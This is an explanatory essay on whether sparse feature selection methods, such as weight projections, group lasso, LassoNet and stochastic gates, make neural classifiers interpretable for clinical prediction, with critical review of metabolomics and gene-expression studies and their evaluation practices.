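# Does sparse feature selection make neural classifiers interpretable for clinical prediction?

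## The claim and the terms it needs

A neural classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes using many numbers that a computer has tuned on examples. In clinical research the cases are patients or tissue samples, and the classes might be tumours with and without a certain mutation. Sparse feature selection is a way of tuning the classifier so that it ignores most of the laboratory measurements and uses only a short list of them. Researchers who build sparse classifiers often claim that the short list makes the decisions interpretable to the people who will use them.

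The claim matters most when a study has far more measurements than patients. A mass spectrometer can yield thousands of signals from one tumour sample, and a gene-expression chip can yield tens of thousands. *Learning a confidence score and the latent space* (Chardin, Gille and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 88 brain tumours, with 7,022 signals from the small molecules in each. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silva and Grisci, 2026) uses 48 liver samples with 22,284 gene-expression measurements each, and 151 breast samples with 54,676 each. A doctor who receives the output "mutation present, probability 0.8" cannot check it by reading seven thousand numbers, but eight look more manageable. Chardin and colleagues consider ordinary neural networks too opaque for decision support in healthcare, and they call their own selection step "crucial for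 interpretability".

### From measurements to a prediction

A *feature* is one measured input, such as the level of one gene. The data form a table with a row for each patient, a column for each feature, and a label giving the patient's true class. A network passes each row through a series of *layers*. Every unit in the first layer multiplies each feature by a *weight*, adds up the products and, in the common design, replaces a negative total by zero. If $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from that feature to unit $j$, the unit's output is

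$$h_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is one more adjustable number. The next layer treats these outputs as its own inputs, and the last layer gives a score for each class, which a final step called softmax turns into probabilities. The formula also shows what it takes to ignore a feature. If all the weights leaving feature $i$ are zero, no change in $x_i$ can change the prediction.

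*Training* sets the weights. The computer starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the known labels and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The first layer of Chardin and colleagues' network has 96 units, so with 7,022 features it has about 674,000 weights. The brain data contain 88 labelled tumours from which to set them.

Eighty-eight patients are far too few for 7,022 features, even for a model as simple as linear regression. Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* that fitting a linear regression amounts to solving one equation per patient, with one unknown per feature and one more for the intercept. For the brain data, this gives 88 equations in 7,023 unknowns. Unless the data are degenerate, infinitely many solutions reproduce every label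 exactly, and this would still be true if the labels were shuffled. Simon, Lam and colleagues (2007) write in *Analysis of Gene Expression Data Using BRB-Array Tools* that with far more features than cases, one can always find features and a model that fit completely random data perfectly, but the model will be useless on new data. Adapting to accidents of the sample in this way is called *overfitting*. Testing features one at a time does not avoid the problem. Rahnenführer and colleagues calculate that a researcher who tests 20,000 features unrelated to the outcome at the usual 5% level can expect about 1,000 to appear significant.

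A fit to the training patients proves very little, so the model has to be tested on other patients. Small studies cannot set many aside, but they can use *cross-validation*. The researcher divides the patients into, for example, four parts, trains on three, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. With 88 tumours, each round trains on 66 and tests on 22, so one extra mistake changes that round's score by about 4.5 percentage points. Simon and colleagues warn against choosing the genes on all the patients and cross-validating only the later steps, because the test patients' data have then already influenced the choice of genes. The selection has to be redone in every round. A stricter standard is to test on *held-out patients*, whose data played no part in training or in the choice of any setting.

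Two performance measures recur in these studies. *Accuracy* is the share of patients whom the classifier puts in the right class. It depends on the mix of classes. In the breast-tumour data that Chardin and colleagues used, 204 of 271 tumours belong to one class, so a rule that always predicts that class is 75% accurate. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient from one class gets a higher score from the classifier than a randomly chosen patient from the other. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1. Random guessing gives 0.5, as does always predicting the larger class.

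Removing features is one remedy for overfitting. It also has a practical benefit, since Rahnenführer and colleagues mention that any laboratory can measure ten genes with standard equipment, whereas a model that uses the whole genome requires a high-throughput platform. Neither benefit requires anyone to understand the classifier, so the claim that removing features makes it interpretable needs separate support.

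### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers call their models interpretable without defining the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept". For a clinical classifier, it covers at least four properties, and a model can have some without the others.

The most modest form of interpretability is knowing which inputs the classifier uses. Sparse feature selection provides this directly, since anyone can list the features that still have a non-zero weight.

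Being able to follow the rule is more demanding. Lipton's strictest test, *simulatability*, is whether a person could take a patient's measurements and the model's parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. A score that adds up five weighted blood values passes. A network in which the same five values feed 96 units has 480 weights in its first layer alone, and the five names do not reveal whether a high value of one of them raises the predicted risk, lowers it, or does one in some patients and the other in the rest. (Size cuts both ways here. Lipton adds that a compact network may be more transparent than a linear model with a great many inputs.)

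A clinician may care less about a classifier's general rule than about why a particular patient got a particular result, since two patients can be assigned to the same class for different reasons. The usual way to explain a single prediction is with an *influence measure*, a number for how much one feature contributed to that prediction. Influence measures are appealing because software can compute them even for a network that nobody can follow. They also call for caution, because a plausible explanation may not reflect how the network actually made the prediction.

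Finally, a researcher may hope to learn something true about the disease, and even a perfectly legible model can fail at this. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because those patients received more aggressive treatment. A reader could see that asthma is an input, which way it pushes the prediction, and how much it changed a particular patient's result, and still wrongly conclude that asthma protects people with pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would harm patients.

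Physicists make the same distinction. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) reserve "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to what the field knows. They consider it relatively common for a model to have a readable structure but no such connection. The two aims can also require different ways of calculating a feature's influence. Suppose two genes rise and fall together and the network uses only one of them. An influence measure can give all the credit to the gene the network uses, or split it between the two because both carry the information. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe this as a choice between fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data, and argue that the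 right choice depends on the application.

Interpretability also depends on the audience. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) observe in *Interpretable machine learning* that a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same genomic model. For example, a biologist looking for a drug target has little use for an explanation of one patient's score, even an exact one.

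### The argument from few inputs

Papers on sparse classifiers seldom set out in full the reasoning that leads from a short list of features to better medicine. Put together from its parts, it has five premises:

1. After selection, few features remain.
2. They are the relevant ones: they carry information about the outcome, alone or together with others, and a different sample of patients or a different random start would lead to the same list.
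3. Researchers can learn something about the disease from them.
4. With so few inputs, a ranking of those inputs by influence, and a two-dimensional picture of the patients, a person can follow the decision.
5. A clinician who sees all this decides better.

Murdoch and colleagues come closest to stating the first three premises. They write that when a model has few enough non-zero parameters, a practitioner can take the corresponding variables to be meaningfully related to the outcome, provided the set is stable. If small changes in the data change which parameters are non-zero, nobody should interpret them. Rahnenführer and colleagues give the same advice, and add that most predictors built from high-dimensional data have poor stability, whatever the fitting method. This makes the second premise hard to satisfy.

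Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* that a human can track a model's reasoning more easily when the model has few features, which supports the step to following the decision. Their leading example, though, is the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero and leaves a weighted sum. A list of inputs and their weights fully states the rule in a weighted sum, but it is only the beginning of the rule in a network. Bektaş and Gönen acknowledge that sparse masks inside a deep network give "a partial window into the model's logic". The fourth premise requires that someone can follow the decision from this partial window, and the ranking and the picture are meant to help them do so.

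The fifth premise usually appears as a remark about trust. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) says that clinicians are unlikely to trust a prediction they cannot understand, "and for good reason". That may well be true, but a clear explanation of a wrong prediction could increase clinicians' trust while making their decisions worse. The framework also gives credit to a model whose important features match what experts expect, such as haemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency. This is a sensible check against nonsense, but it conflicts with the hope of discovery because a real new marker would count against the model.

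These premises can fail separately. Counting shows whether few features remain, but a procedure set to keep ten features will keep ten even from a table of random numbers. A rule that uses ten irrelevant features is as easy to follow as one that uses ten relevant ones, so the fourth premise can hold where the second and third do not. The fifth concerns people, so no calculation on stored patient data can settle it. It might even be true of an opaque tool. Lipton remarks that if trust means only confidence that a model performs well, then sufficient accuracy would be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose.

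Authors tend to offer evidence for the early part of the argument. Suwa and colleagues place a layer with one weight per feature in front of an already trained network, train only that layer, and read its weights as a ranking of the inputs. They conclude that this enhances interpretability. Their experiments measured predictive performance, how well the classes separated in a two-dimensional plot, and how closely the weights agreed between rounds of cross-validation. Suwa and colleagues also tested whether the layer found the informative features in artificial data with a known answer. These measures are reasonable, but most of them concern whether the features are few, relevant and stable, and no clinician took part in the experiments.

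### Two networks called SAE

Chardin and colleagues use the abbreviation SAE for a *supervised autoencoder*, a network that compresses each patient's measurements to a few numbers, rebuilds the measurements from those numbers, and also predicts the class from them. Theirs compresses each patient to two numbers, which produces the two-dimensional picture. It sets the weights leaving some features to zero, so it ignores the same features for every patient. SAE can also mean a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that re-expresses the internal activations of a large, already trained model as a long list of mostly zero values, each ideally matching one concept. In *Glyph*, for example, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took models of the CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory values of 41,628 patients and extracted 397 concepts that predict later disease. *Near-Linear Time Projection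 onto the $\ell_{1,\infty}$ Ball; Application to Sparse Autoencoders* (2023) concerns a supervised autoencoder despite its title, and the projection is a method for setting weights to zero.

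## How a weight projection removes inputs from a network

A network can still use every feature when most of its weights are zero. Suppose the first layer has 100 units, so that each feature has 100 weights. If 99 of those weights are zero for every feature, 99% of the first-layer weights are zero, but each feature still feeds one unit, so a laboratory still has to measure it. Most features also remain in use when the zeros are random. If each weight has a 99% chance of being zero, independently of the others, all 100 of a feature's weights are zero with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Of 10,000 features, roughly 6,300 would remain.

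Removing a feature from a network requires all the weights leaving that feature to be zero, a pattern called *structured sparsity*. A *selected feature* keeps at least one non-zero weight. Chardin and colleagues create zeros in their brain-tumour classifier with a *projection*, which replaces a weight matrix with a nearby one whose size does not exceed a set limit, the *radius*. A smaller radius removes more features. Where the zeros fall depends on how the matrix's size is measured.

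### Norms, penalties and constraints

A *norm* is a rule that turns a list or table of numbers into a single size. The $\ell_1$ norm of a list is the sum of its absolute values, so the list (3, −1) has size 4. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to unit $j$, two norms for the whole matrix are

$$\|W\|_{1,1}=\sum_i\sum_j |w_{ij}|,\qquad \|W\|_{1,\infty}=\sum_i \max_j |w_{ij}|.$$

The $\ell_{1,1}$ norm adds up the absolute values of all the weights, so it equals the $\ell_1$ norm of the matrix written as a single list. The $\ell_{1,\infty}$ norm adds up only the largest absolute weight of each feature. For example, if three features feed two units with weights A = (3, −1), B = (1, 0.6) and C = (0.4, −0.4), the $\ell_{1,1}$ norm is 6.4 and the $\ell_{1,\infty}$ norm is 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 4.4.

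Shrinking any weight reduces the $\ell_{1,1}$ norm, so zeros can appear anywhere in the matrix. Setting feature A's second weight to zero doesn't reduce the $\ell_{1,\infty}$ norm, because A's contribution depends only on its largest weight, 3. This norm falls only when a feature's largest weight shrinks, and when that weight reaches zero, the feature's other weights are zero too.

Perez, Condat and Barlaud (2023), in *Near-Linear Time Projection onto the $\ell_{1,\infty}$ Ball*, compared the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_{1,\infty}$ projections on 1,000 artificial samples with 10,000 features, 64 of them informative. The $\ell_1$ projection removed 81.9% of the features and left about 1,800. The $\ell_{1,\infty}$ projection removed 99.6% and left about 40, with higher accuracy (92.8% against 89.1%). With only about 40 features left, the second network must have dropped some of the 64 informative ones.

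Researchers can use a norm as a penalty or as a constraint. The Lasso, in its usual form, uses a penalty. It minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the norm, where $\lambda$ is a number the researcher sets. A projection enforces a constraint, which is that the norm may not exceed the radius $\eta$. In linear regression the two are interchangeable because every $\lambda$ has a matching limit, but this is not guaranteed for networks. A projection also gives exact zeros at once. According to *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), an $\ell_1$ penalty under ordinary gradient descent does not, and the researcher has to pick a cutoff afterwards. The penalty pulls each weight towards zero by the same amount at every step, however small the weight already is, so a weight close to zero overshoots and then moves back and forth around zero.

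In *Multi-level projection with exponential parallel speedup*, Perez and Barlaud (2024) also prefer a constraint because it saves computation, as the model doesn't have to be refitted for a series of values of $\lambda$. The saving is smaller than it sounds, since users still have to try several radii.

### The bilevel algorithm

The exact projection finds the matrix within the limit that is closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared changes. Barlaud, Perez and Marmorat (2024), in *A new Linear Time Bi-level $\ell_{1,\infty}$ projection*, replace it with a simpler calculation:

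1. For each feature, take the largest absolute weight. This gives one number per feature.
2. Project that list onto the $\ell_1$ ball of radius $\eta$, which is the set of all lists whose absolute values add up to at most $\eta$. To do so, subtract the same amount from every entry and replace negative results by zero, choosing the amount so that the new entries add up to exactly $\eta$. (If the list is already within the limit, nothing changes.)
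3. Treat each new entry as a limit for its feature, and clip the feature's weights at it. A weight beyond the limit shrinks to the limit and keeps its sign. Smaller weights stay as they are.

In the example, suppose the radius is 3. The largest weights of A, B and C are (3, 1, 0.4), which add up to 4.4. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives (2.5, 0.5, −0.1), and replacing the negative entry with zero gives (2.5, 0.5, 0), which adds up to 3. Clipping each input's weights to these limits changes A's to (2.5, −1) and B's to (0.5, 0.5). C's limit is zero, so both its weights become zero and the network ignores C.

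The exact projection of the same matrix gives A = (2.4, −1), B = (0.5, 0.5) and C = (0.1, −0.1), so it keeps C. The result is slightly closer to the original matrix, with squared changes totalling 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the bilevel projection. The exact projection removes a feature only when the sum of its absolute weights is small enough, whereas the bilevel projection considers only the largest absolute weight. The bilevel projection is therefore more likely to remove a feature with many small weights. Barlaud and colleagues accept its larger squared error, arguing that squared error is no more relevant to their purpose than any other measure of distance. Measured in the $\ell_{1,\infty}$ norm, both methods change the example matrix by 1.4.

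The difference between the bilevel and exact versions depends on the data. On artificial data with 2,000 features, Perez and Barlaud removed 94.7% of the features with the bilevel version and 90.6% with the exact one, leaving about 107 and 189 features, at nearly the same accuracy. On 2,944 signals from urine samples, the bilevel version removed 95.8% and the exact one 95.6%.

The bilevel version is also faster. For $n$ units and $m$ features, its running time is $O(nm)$, which grows in proportion to the number of weights. The usual exact algorithms take $O(nm\log(nm))$ because they sort the weights. On a laptop, the bilevel version ran about 2.5 times as fast as the best existing method. The speedup could help with very large networks, but it matters little for a clinical classifier with a few hundred thousand first-layer weights, especially as the training procedure below uses the projection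 only once.

The brain-tumour classifier uses an $\ell_{1,1}$ constraint rather than $\ell_{1,\infty}$. The $\ell_{1,1}$ norm only adds up single weights, and Perez and Barlaud confirm that the plain $\ell_{1,1}$ projection gives no structured sparsity. Their bilevel version produces structured sparsity by adding up each feature's absolute weights, projecting the list of sums, and then projecting each feature's weights onto an $\ell_1$ ball with that feature's own limit. Chardin and colleagues describe the same order of steps, and their plots of the first layer show whole features going to zero, where an $\ell_1$ constraint left scattered weights. The structure therefore comes from the algorithm, and readers can't tell from the norm's name alone whether a network has dropped any features.

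In the example, projecting at radius 3 changes the sums from (4, 1.6, 0.8) to (2.7, 0.3, 0). A's weights become (2.35, −0.35) and B's become (0.3, 0). The projection removes C again, but this time it also sets one of B's two weights to zero.

### Train, project, rewind, retrain

The projection is one step in a longer procedure, which Perez, Condat and Barlaud set out:

1. Train the full network from random starting weights.
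2. Project the first-layer weights and record which ones become zero.
3. Rewind the surviving weights to the random values they had at the start.
4. Train again, keeping the zeros frozen.

(They call this "double descent". The term more often refers to something unrelated, a test error that falls, rises and falls again as a network grows.)

Rewinding discards the clipped values. In the example, only C's zero weights carry over to the second training, not the 2.5 or the 0.5s. The projection therefore determines which features stay but not how much each one counts, and the retrained weights can exceed the radius. The choice of features depends on the first training, when the network had access to all of them and could overfit. A feature that matched the labels in this sample by chance may have large weights at the end of step 1, in which case the projection will keep it as it would a useful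 one.

Both rounds of training minimise the same loss. For a supervised autoencoder, the problem is

$$\min_W\ \mathcal{H}(Y,Z)+\alpha\,\psi(X,\widehat X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|W\|\le\eta .$$

Here $X$ holds the measurements, $Y$ the true classes, $Z$ the few numbers to which the network compresses each patient's measurements, and $\widehat X$ the rebuilt measurements. The first term, the cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for each patient, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. The second term is the Huber loss. In its common form, it equals $r^2/2$ for an error $r$ smaller than 1 in size and $|r|-\tfrac12$ for a larger one, so a single extreme measurement does not dominate the total. The number $\alpha$ sets how much rebuilding counts relative to classification.

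The rebuilding term also affects which features are selected, because the network has to rebuild all the original features, including those it no longer receives as inputs. A feature that is correlated with many others helps rebuild them even if it has nothing to do with the disease, so being on the final list does not by itself show that a feature helps predict the class.

The radius does not specify how many features to keep. The best radius was 0.1 for the exact projection of the 10,000 artificial features. In Perez and Barlaud's experiments, it was 0.75 for the exact projection and 1 for the bilevel projection. These values mean little outside their own setting. Chardin and colleagues chose the radius with the highest accuracy in cross-validation. This is a sensible way to get a good classifier, but it does not aim for the shortest list of features, and two radii with almost equal accuracy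 may leave lists of quite different lengths. If researchers use the same cross-validation to pick the radius and to report accuracy, the reported figure is the best of several attempts and will tend to be too high, so a fair estimate needs held-out patients.

The projection compares weights across features, so the units of measurement also affect which features it keeps. Suppose the laboratory starts recording feature C in a unit ten times as large. The recorded values shrink to a tenth, so C's weights must be (4, −4) to give the same outputs. The largest weights for the three features are then (3, 1, 4), and projecting them onto radius 3 gives (1, 0, 2). The projection now keeps C and removes B, although nothing about the patients has changed. Real training would not arrive at exactly these weights, because the size of each update also depends on the size of the feature's values, but the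 selection would still depend on the units.

The usual remedy is to rescale every feature to the same spread before training, with the scaling calculated from the training patients only. Perez and Barlaud applied a logarithm to the urine data to even out the variability. A logarithm also turns a change of units into a constant shift, which the network can offset with its other adjustable numbers. But it does not equalise the spread, so features that vary by large factors between patients may still need smaller weights than those that barely vary.

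### Accuracy with and without the projection

Barlaud and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known number of informative features, and on single-cell data from an experiment that used CRISPR interference, which reduces the activity of chosen genes. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best radius for each projection.

| Data | Samples | Features | No projection | Exact $\ell_{1,\infty}$ | Bilevel $\ell_{1,\infty}$ |
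|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 64 informative | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80.3 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Artificial, 16 informative | 1,000 | 1,000 | 74.6 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Single cells | 779 | 10,000 | 84.6 | 92.7 | 93.9 |

The gain in accuracy from removing features is far larger than the variation between runs, which was about 1 to 3 points. The gain is also larger where fewer features carry information, as one would expect if the unprojected network is fitting noise. On the cell data, the bilevel projection scored 1.2 points higher than the exact projection, but each score has a spread of 1.8 points, so the two are about equally accurate.

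The comparison favors the projection in two ways. The baseline is the same network without feature selection, so the table shows that selecting features works better than using all of them, but not that this method works better than a simpler one such as the Lasso. The projected networks also had an extra parameter to tune, the radius. The third dataset needs some care in a clinical argument because its 779 samples are individual cells, not patients. Separating cells from a single experiment doesn't test whether a classifier can handle differences in age, treatment or sample storage.

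### Other ways to switch off an input

The closest relative of the projection is the *group lasso*, a penalty that treats all the weights leaving a feature as one group:

$$\lambda\sum_i \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}.$$

Because of the square root, the penalty favors shrinking all the weights in a group to zero together. *Integrated Feature Selection for classification and Representation Learning with Group-Lasso Siamese Networks* (Pal and Singh, 2026) adds this penalty to a Siamese network, which is trained on whether two samples share a class rather than on the class labels themselves. The network processes both samples with the same weights and learns to place their outputs close together if they belong to the same class and far apart if they do not. If $D$ is the distance between the two outputs, a pair from the same class adds $D^2/2$ to the loss. A pair from different classes adds $\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D^2)$,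 which is zero once the squared distance reaches the margin $m$.

The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, but not always to exactly zero, so Pal and Singh rank the features by the size of their weight groups and keep a percentage that the researcher chooses. In leukaemia data with 72 samples and 7,070 genes, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 98% accuracy with the top 5% of genes (about 354), against 87% with all of them. The network in that test used a distance suited to sparse data; with ordinary Euclidean distance, the top 5% gave 90%. Pal and Singh tested the classifiers on repeated 70 to 30 splits of the samples, but they don't make clear whether the Siamese network had already ranked the genes using all 72. If it had, the test samples influenced the selection and the 98% is too high.

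Group penalties also shrink the weights of the features that stay. *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (2023) counters this with a penalty that grows more and more slowly as a feature's weights get larger, so it shrinks strong features less than weak ones.

LassoNet removes features through a second route from input to output. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, give each feature a *skip connection*, a single weight $s_i$ that links it directly to the output, alongside its usual weights into the hidden units. They then solve

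$$\min_{s,W}\ L(s,W)+\lambda\sum_i|s_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |w_{ij}|\le M\,|s_i|\ \text{ for every unit } j,$$

where $L$ is the prediction error. If $s_i$ is zero, every $w_{ij}$ must be zero as well, and the feature is gone. If $s_i$ is 0.2 and $M$ has its default value of 10, the feature's weights into the hidden units can be anything between −2 and 2. With $M=0$ only the direct connections remain and the model is the ordinary Lasso. As $M$ grows without limit, the constraint disappears.

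This design favours features with a straightforward linear effect. A feature that matters only in combination with another can still be selected, but only if its skip weight is non-zero, which the penalty discourages. LassoNet's penalty does produce exact zeros, because after each ordinary training step a separate calculation shrinks the skip weights and brings the other weights within their limits.

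Training starts from the full network and raises $\lambda$ in small steps until no feature is left. One run therefore yields a series of networks, from all features down to none, and the researcher can see how each reduction affects accuracy. Removing features lowered accuracy on all six datasets that Lemhadri and colleagues tested. With 50 features, accuracy was 95.8% on mouse brain proteins, against 99.0% with all 77, and 88.5% on recordings of spoken letters, against 95.3% with all 617. All six datasets had many more samples than features. The large gains in the table above come from data with at least as many features as samples, where overfitting is worse, so they are not evidence that sparse networks are generally more accurate.

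Lemhadri and colleagues also warn that LassoNet gives no p-values and that its findings need to be checked with hypothesis tests or expert knowledge. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) criticizes the method for selecting features based on predictive performance alone.

A *stochastic gate* leaves the weights alone and multiplies the feature itself by a number between 0 and 1. In *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, the gate for feature $i$ is

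$$z_i=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \mu_i+\varepsilon_i)\big),$$

where $\mu_i$ is adjustable and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn afresh during training. The noise solves a technical problem. One would like to penalise the number of open gates, but a count moves in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. With the noise, each gate has a probability of being open, $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu_i$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, for instance, that probability is 84%. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of features in use. Because it depends on how many features there are and not on the size of their weights, it does not shrink the weights of the features that stay.

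After training, the method removes the noise and fixes each gate at $\max(0,\min(1,\mu_i))$. On artificial data, the gates settled at 0 or 1. When the signal is weak, training until they settle can cause overfitting, so the paper recommends stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5. Weak signals are common in clinical data, so the selected features may depend on the cutoff.

The selection layer that Suwa and colleagues place in front of a trained network is a simpler gate, without noise. Its weights start at 1, so the network initially receives its usual inputs. A penalty then pulls the weights down, and any weight that falls below zero counts as zero. The trained network learned from all the features and uses them again if the layer is removed, so a zero weight means only that the combined model ignores that feature.

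On the 48 liver samples, the layer raised accuracy from 80.0% to 82.7%. This change is small given that each test set held about five samples and accuracy varied by about 7 points between rounds. Suwa and colleagues also found the method less suited to problems with several classes. Because each feature has a single weight, the layer cannot mark a gene as useful for distinguishing one of six tumour types but useless for the other five.

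All these methods end in a network that can combine the surviving features in any way. Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, also restrict how the features combine. Their model learns a separate curve for each of a few features and adds up the results, so one could plot each curve to see what the feature contributes. They also prove a bound on how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. The bound grows in proportion to the number of selected features but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate features, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles the logarithmic factor. However, a sum of one-feature curves cannot represent the effect of two genes that matter only together.

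### A different list for each patient

The methods so far produce one list of features for everybody. *GRAFT* (2026), a model that predicts survival times, uses stochastic gates and deliberately gives all patients in a training batch the same gates, so that it learns which features matter in the population and not in individual cases. *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2021) does the opposite. A second network, the *gating network*, takes in all of a patient's measurements and computes that patient's own gates:

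$$z_i^{(k)}=\max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ 0.5+\mu_i^{(k)}+\varepsilon_i^{(k)})\big),$$

where $k$ stands for the patient. The prediction network then receives only the features whose gates are open. For a new patient, the gating network computes a new set of gates without the noise.

A clinician is likely to ask why a particular patient got a particular result, and this approach suits that question. Two patients may have the same diagnosis for different biological reasons, and a shared list has to include the features for both. Separate lists can each be shorter. If a subgroup of tumours depends on three genes that are irrelevant elsewhere, those genes can appear for that subgroup only.

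But the short list no longer includes every input the system uses, because the gating network takes in every feature. The laboratory therefore has to measure thousands of signals to find out which five matter for a particular patient. A change in a feature whose gate is closed can still alter the prediction by opening or closing other gates, whereas a feature that a projection has removed from the network can't affect the prediction. There is also no single list for a biologist to follow up or another hospital to check. Finding out why the system picked these five features for this patient requires understanding the gating network, which is as opaque as any other network.

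The choice of features can itself encode the diagnosis. For example, a gating network could let through only gene 1 for patients it classes as ill and only gene 2 for the rest. The prediction network could then get the same answers by detecting which input is not zero, whatever the levels of the genes. A doctor would see one gene as the explanation for each patient, when the gating network had already made the decision using all the measurements.

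## What the clinical studies selected and how well they predicted

Chardin and colleagues tested their supervised autoencoder on three metabolomics datasets, which record the small molecules in a sample. The lung dataset contains 2,944 signals from the urine of each of 469 people with lung cancer and 536 without. The breast dataset contains measurements of 161 molecules in 271 tumours, and the task is to identify the tumours that over-produce the oestrogen receptor. The brain dataset contains 7,022 signals from each of 88 tumours, and the task is to detect a mutation in the enzyme isocitrate dehydrogenase (IDH). Pathologists use this mutation to classify these tumours.

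The study compared the autoencoder with an ordinary network of the same structure and with three older methods. Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), a standard linear method in metabolomics, combines correlated signals into a few weighted sums. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A random forest classifies by majority vote among many decision trees. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 12 tests (four-fold cross-validation with three random seeds).

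| Method | Lung | Breast | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 81.2 | 90.2 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary network | 78.3 | 89.0 | 75.8 |
| PLS-DA | 76.6 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| SVM | 76.3 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Random forest | 72.5 | 80.2 | 86.7 |

The sparse autoencoder has the highest accuracy on all three datasets, leading the runner-up by 3.0 points on the lung data (about 30 people), 1.1 on the breast data (about three tumours) and 5.7 on the brain data (about five tumours). Chardin and colleagues give no spread for these averages, so the lead on the breast data could easily be luck. The lead on the brain data depends partly on the loss function used in the reconstruction term, which has nothing to do with feature selection. With squared error instead of the Huber loss, accuracy on the brain data was 88.6%, only 1.5 points above the SVM.

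The ordinary network did worst on the brain data, where features outnumber patients 80 to 1. It lacks both the projection and the rebuilding step, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Perez, Condat and Barlaud tested the projection separately on the lung data. Their autoencoder was 77.1% accurate without a projection and 81.1% accurate with the $\ell_{1,\infty}$ projection, which suggests that most of the gain on those data comes from removing features. The scores varied by 2 to 3.5 points between runs.

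The random forest had a higher AUC than Chardin and colleagues' network on the breast data (0.88 against 0.85), although they conclude that their network outperforms every other method regardless of dataset size. A classifier can rank patients well and still have low accuracy if the cutoff between the classes is in the wrong place, which happens easily when three-quarters of the tumours belong to one class.

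The AUC figures need some caution. *A new semi-supervised classification method using a supervised autoencoder for biomedical applications* (Gille, Guyard and Barlaud, 2023) trained a similar network on the same lung data after hiding 40% of the labels, then tested it on the patients whose labels were hidden. Its accuracy was 82.6%, close to the earlier 81.2%, but its AUC was 0.90 instead of 0.81. The two papers may have calculated the AUC differently. An AUC calculated from the predicted classes rather than the scores behind them tends to be close to the accuracy, and in the 2022 paper, every AUC for the lung and brain data is within 3 points of the matching accuracy.

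An accuracy of about 80% is also less useful in practice than it seems. Chardin, Humbert and colleagues (2021), in *Primal-dual for classification with rejection (PD-CR)*, reached 79.4% on the same urine samples with a linear method, and wrote that this may be high enough to consider it for lung-cancer screening. But nearly half the people in the lung data have cancer, a far higher share than in a screening programme. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people have lung cancer, and the test is right for 79.4% of people with cancer and 79.4% of people without it. It would find 79 of the 100 cancers and raise a false alarm for about 2,040 of the other 9,900 people, so 96% of its alarms would be false.

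### What choosing the radius can add to the score

Chardin and colleagues chose the radius by cross-validated accuracy and do not describe a separate group of patients for the final test. If they used the same folds to report accuracy, the published figures will tend to be too high.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a researcher tries ten radii that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 90%. With 88 tumours, the standard deviation of a measured accuracy is about

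$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{88}}\approx 3.2\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the researcher would report an accuracy of about 95%. The actual excess would be smaller, because all ten scores come from the same tumours and tend to rise and fall together. But even half that excess would account for much of the lead on the brain data. The lung result is less affected, because the standard deviation is only 1.2 points with 1,005 people and an accuracy near 81%.

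The other methods did not all have the same chance to score well by luck. Chardin and colleagues searched over the SVM's main setting, but they ran PLS-DA with four components and the random forest with 400 trees of limited depth. A fairer design, called *nested cross-validation*, would split the training patients again in each round to tune every method, and use the remaining quarter of patients only for the final score. This takes more computing time but requires no additional patients.

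### One molecule behind the brain result

The brain data are a good test of what a network has learned, because biologists already know which features it should select. The mutated IDH enzyme produces a molecule called 2-hydroxyglutarate. In the 2021 study, Chardin and colleagues found that this molecule's main signals were about 33 times as strong in mutated tumours as in the others. In the 2022 study, the five most influential features in the sparse autoencoder all came from 2-hydroxyglutarate.

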